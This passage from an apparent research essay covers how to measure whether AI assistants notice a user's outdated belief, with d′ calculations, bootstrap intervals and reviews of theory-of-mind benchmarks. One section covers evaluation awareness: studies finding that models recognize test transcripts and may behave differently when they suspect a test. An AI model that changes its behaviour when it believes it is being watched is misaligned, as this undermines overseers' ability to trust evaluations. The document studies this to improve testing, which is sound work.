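The function z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve. Half of the curve lies below 0, so z(0.50) = 0. Similarly, z(0.60) is about 0.253, z(0.95) is 1.645 and z(0.10) is −1.282. For the assistant in the table,

uncued d′ = z(0.60) − z(0.10) ≈ 1.53

cued d′ = z(0.95) − z(0.10) ≈ 2.93

The nervous assistant scores 1.645 − 0.674 = 0.97, well below 1.53. An assistant that warned Ana in 60 cases of each kind would score 0.

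If a company tells its assistant to be more careful, the threshold drops and warnings of both kinds become more common, but d′ should stay about the same. Going from 60 and 10 warnings to 77 and 22, for instance, leaves it at 1.51. In the largest OLMo 2 model, adding the verb "thinks" shrank the gap between answers to false-belief and true-belief passages from 58 points to 33, but d′ barely changed, from 1.63 to 1.67. The verb may therefore have mostly lowered the threshold for saying that the character was wrong.

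In the formula for d′, the false-alarm rate is the share of occasions without any need on which the assistant spoke up. *PRISM* (2026) reports false-alarm rates above 50% for earlier helper agents, including one based on GPT-4o, and cuts the rate to 23% with a new method. But its false-alarm rates and precision scores add up to 100%, so its rate must be the share of offers that were unwanted, which depends on how often users need help.

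The formula also fails for a perfect score, because z(1) is infinite. The usual correction is to add 0.5 to each count of warnings and 1 to each total number of cases. With 100 cases per cell, the highest possible d′ is then about 5.2.

### How sure the tester can be

The assistant's d′ rose by 1.39 with the cue, but another 400 cases would give a somewhat different figure. When p is the warning rate in n independent cases, the variance of z(p) is roughly

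p(1 − p) / (n × φ²)

where φ is the height of the bell curve at z(p). The four cells contribute 0.016 and 0.029 without the cue, and 0.045 and 0.029 with it. The sum is 0.119, and its square root, 0.345, is the standard error of the difference. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 0.71 to 2.07. The cue clearly helped this assistant, but it is hard to say by how much. Halving the width of the interval would take about 400 cases per cell.

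The tester would probably use each log twice, with and without the cue, so the results from the two versions would not be independent. A bootstrap can account for this. The tester draws cases at random from the original set, with replacement, until the new set is as large as the original, keeping each case's results from both versions together. The tester repeats this thousands of times, recalculates the difference in d′ each time, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the 95% confidence interval. If the 100 cases are ten stories with the names changed, the tester should draw whole stories instead of cases, because otherwise the interval will be much too narrow.

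The four cells also improve the earlier estimate of initiation, which required a guess about how an assistant behaves when it doesn't mentalize. An assistant that isn't considering what Ana has seen can't tell the two logs apart, so it should warn her equally often in both. Subtracting one warning rate from the other removes these warnings:

i = (0.60 − 0.10) / (0.95 − 0.10) = 0.59

The assistant started to consider Ana's belief in about 59% of the uncued cases, with an interval from roughly 45% to 73%. This estimate still assumes that the cue affects only initiation, but the formula can now reveal some cases where that assumption is false. For the verb "thinks" in OLMo 2, it gives 58/33, or 176%, which is impossible for a probability, so the verb must have affected something other than initiation.

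### Cases that look like tests

A model that has read hundreds of Sally-Anne stories may treat any story in which someone leaves and something moves as another one, and look for the false belief. Ackerman searched a body of text to check that it contained few games like the one with the bag and the box. A tester can do the same for office logs, and can vary what changes (a price, a meeting room, a delivery address) and how the person misses the change. The cases also have to stay private, because developers may train on published ones.

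Models can also recognize a test from its general character, which researchers call evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models transcripts of AI systems at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5. The scores ran from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of three companies scored higher than that company's older ones.

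An assistant might suspect that Ana's request is a test if the log is too tidy or if the replaced file is the only one in the folder that matters. It might then look for a hidden problem, so the suspicion itself would act as a cue. The uncued score would then overstate how often the assistant notices such problems in real work, and the test would underestimate the effect of the cue.

The evidence so far suggests that models often recognize when they are being tested, but that this changes their behaviour little. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being tested much more often than earlier models, and that its internal activity largely distinguishes tests from real use, with "only modest behavioral effects" so far. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) also found such an internal distinction in every model it examined. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition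 Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that other researchers found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. Still, an outside evaluator once declined to give a verdict on a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognize the evaluation.

The effects may not be as modest here, because a model that detects a likely test of its attention only has to look more closely. It doesn't have to decide whether to behave differently, as it would in a test of its values.

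Testers can reduce the problem by building cases from real folders, with permission, and leaving in the irrelevant material. They can also show the finished transcripts to a fresh copy of the model, ask whether each came from a test, and calculate d′ separately for those it takes to be real. The transcripts should be the model's own, because Li and colleagues found that which model had written a real transcript accounted for 11% of the variation in ratings, and that every judge found those by Claude Opus 4.5 the most lifelike.

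Asking a model whether it is being tested is itself a cue. Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper bound on unprompted awareness, because a model that can't spot a test when asked is unlikely to do so unasked. They list unprompted awareness as an open problem, so research on evaluation awareness has the same gap as research on theory of mind.

### When a silent assistant has noticed

An assistant may notice that Ana is out of date and say nothing because it isn't allowed to. Companies often tell assistants to carry out requests without comment, and an assistant that obeyed would fail every false-belief case. *HALO* takes this into account by requiring that help stay within the user's authority. Gurney and colleagues give the example of an AI shopping assistant that watches someone buy an expensive treat. If its developer has told it to think about waste, it might bring up the budget,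 and otherwise it might keep quiet. Bringing up the budget could spoil a celebration, while keeping quiet could leave the account overdrawn.

The instructions in all four cells should therefore say that the assistant may raise anything relevant with Ana before acting. This slightly encourages the assistant to speak up, but it doesn't mention what she knows. The tester could also choose a task where the information clearly belongs. For example, if Ana asks for talking points for her call with the client, the assistant can put the changed figures at the top without interrupting her.

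Another assistant may notice what Ana believes and be free to speak, but not realize that it should warn her. *EnactToM* checks for failures unrelated to mentalizing by first running its tasks with all private information revealed. The equivalent for Ana is a fifth cell, with a note in the log that she hasn't seen Tuesday's version. If the assistant still sends the file without comment, its silence in the first cell is no evidence that it failed to consider her belief.

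Reading what a model writes before it acts won't always show whether it considered what someone else knows. If it writes "Ana hasn't seen this version", it has evidently considered what she knows, but if it writes nothing about her, it may still have done so. In Ackerman's game, recent models with reasoning switched off gave only their action, yet they did about as well as people at deciding whether a teammate needed help. Li and colleagues make the same point about evaluation awareness. Models without written reasoning mention being tested less than 1% of the time, but they don't obviously behave as if they were unaware of it.

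A count of such remarks therefore gives only a minimum. Suppose the assistant mentions Ana's view in 35 of the 60 cases in which it warns her. The other 25 warnings might have come from a general habit of caution or from reasoning it didn't write down. The true-belief cases can help distinguish the two, because a general habit of caution would produce warnings there too.

### What people would do

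Without human results, nobody knows whether 60 warnings in 100 is a good score, because experienced office assistants might catch 90 of Ana's mistakes or only 40. Their responses are also the best guide to the right answers. If most of them would mention Tuesday's replacement even after seeing that Ana had opened the new file, a warning in that true-belief case isn't a fault, and the tester should rewrite the case.

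People are harder to test than models because they remember earlier cases. After one question about what Ana believes, a participant will look for false beliefs in every later case, so the uncued cases have to come first, as in the experiment with Buzz. Even then, someone who has noticed one user with an outdated belief will look for more. The cleanest design is to give each person a single uncued case, hidden among ordinary errands, and ask them afterwards what they thought the study was about. That takes 200 people for the two uncued cells alone, which probably helps explain why human baselines in this field are so small, such as Ackerman's, which had ten participants.

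### Choosing the same word as a partner

*Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) uses a game that looks nothing like a false-belief story to test how models use what others know. The game relies on Schelling points, which are choices that stand out enough for people to converge on them without communicating. Two copies of a model each receive a profession and the same four words, and they win only if they pick the same word. In one game, a tailor and a surgeon choose from "fabric", "scalpel", "stitches" and "bicycle".

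The best choice depends on who knows what:

| What the players know | Best word | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Each knows the other's profession | Stitches | It fits both professions |
| The tailor knows the partner is a surgeon, but the surgeon knows nothing about the tailor | Scalpel | The surgeon can't aim for a tailor's word, so the tailor has to adapt |
| Neither knows the other's profession | Bicycle | It doesn't depend on either profession |

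Fourteen models played ten scenarios under each of these conditions with three prompts, for 1,260 games in total. Gemini 3.1 Pro was nearly perfect in the first two conditions. The other models ranged from very small open models to a light version of Gemini. For most of them, both players chose the best word in only about 20% to 30% of games in the second condition. Two players choosing at random would do so in one game out of 16. The usual mistake was for the player who knew more to ignore what the partner didn't know and choose "fabric" or "stitches".

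Comparing the prompts comes close to comparing cued and uncued play. One prompt asked only for a word, another asked the model to think step by step, and a third told it to consider what each player knew about the other. When neither player knew the other's profession, even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled without the third prompt. Most other models nearly always failed without it and succeeded in 10% to 30% of games with it, which is what we would expect if they failed to initiate mentalizing on their own.

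However, every prompt gives cues by spelling out who knows what, with sentences such as "They know that you know who they are." A model that reads this doesn't have to notice on its own that knowledge matters, as it would if it read log entries about Ana. The game also involves ignorance but no false beliefs, so it can't be used to test whether a model represents someone's mistaken belief.

There are no human results either, and they matter a great deal here because it isn't obvious that two strangers would settle on "bicycle". Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the scenarios, so the words reflect its associations, which may have helped it get the top score. Each model also played against itself, and two copies with the same tendencies can agree without mentalizing. With ten games per condition and prompt, a model that wins three could plausibly have a true success rate between about 11% and 60%. Rocca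 and colleagues call the work a pilot study and plan to add human pairs, mixed pairs of models and deception.

### Interactive tests and separate scores

Wagner and colleagues divide mentalizing into deciding how deeply to do it and then doing it correctly. They propose tests in which the model takes part in changing situations. These should vary in how far people cooperate and sometimes leave out relevant information, so that the model would have to decide for itself when to consider other people's mental states. The proposal doesn't include a finished test or a scoring rule, and interaction makes scoring harder because a model that does badly over twenty turns may have planned badly, forgotten something or misread a reply. Distinguishing these causes would require matched true-belief situations and a cued version of each.

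Their list of possible errors also shows a limit of the four-cell design. They distinguish mentalizing that is missing, mentalizing that goes wrong, and mentalizing that wasn't needed. Missing mentalizing lowers the uncued score, and faulty mentalizing lowers both the cued and uncued scores. But the design can't distinguish an assistant that considers Ana's belief, finds it correct and sends the file from one that never thought about her. It can therefore count needless warnings, but it misses needless mentalizing that doesn't lead to a warning. That mentalizing still uses computing time and perhaps reduces the user's privacy.

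Saxena and colleagues ask that every benchmark report its explicit and applied scores separately. Llama-3.1-8B's overall score of 51.5% on SimpleToM looks like guessing and hides the wide gap between its awareness and behaviour scores. Benchmarks should publish both figures, since doing so takes little extra work. Saxena and colleagues also recommend reporting how much various kinds of help improve each score, but warn that errors that persist despite every kind of help don't prove that a model is incapable.

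But both scores come from questions about a character, so neither says how often a model would have thought of the character unasked.

Ackerman's game comes closest to the four cells, because the model has to act and its teammate's belief can be true or false. But the rules state at length that players outside the room don't know what happens inside, and each scenario ends with an announcement of who will be questioned. In the version with questions about beliefs, the model also answers with a word instead of acting. Adding a cue while keeping the action would allow a direct comparison between cued and uncued versions, although the announcement would still make the uncued version easier than Ana's request.
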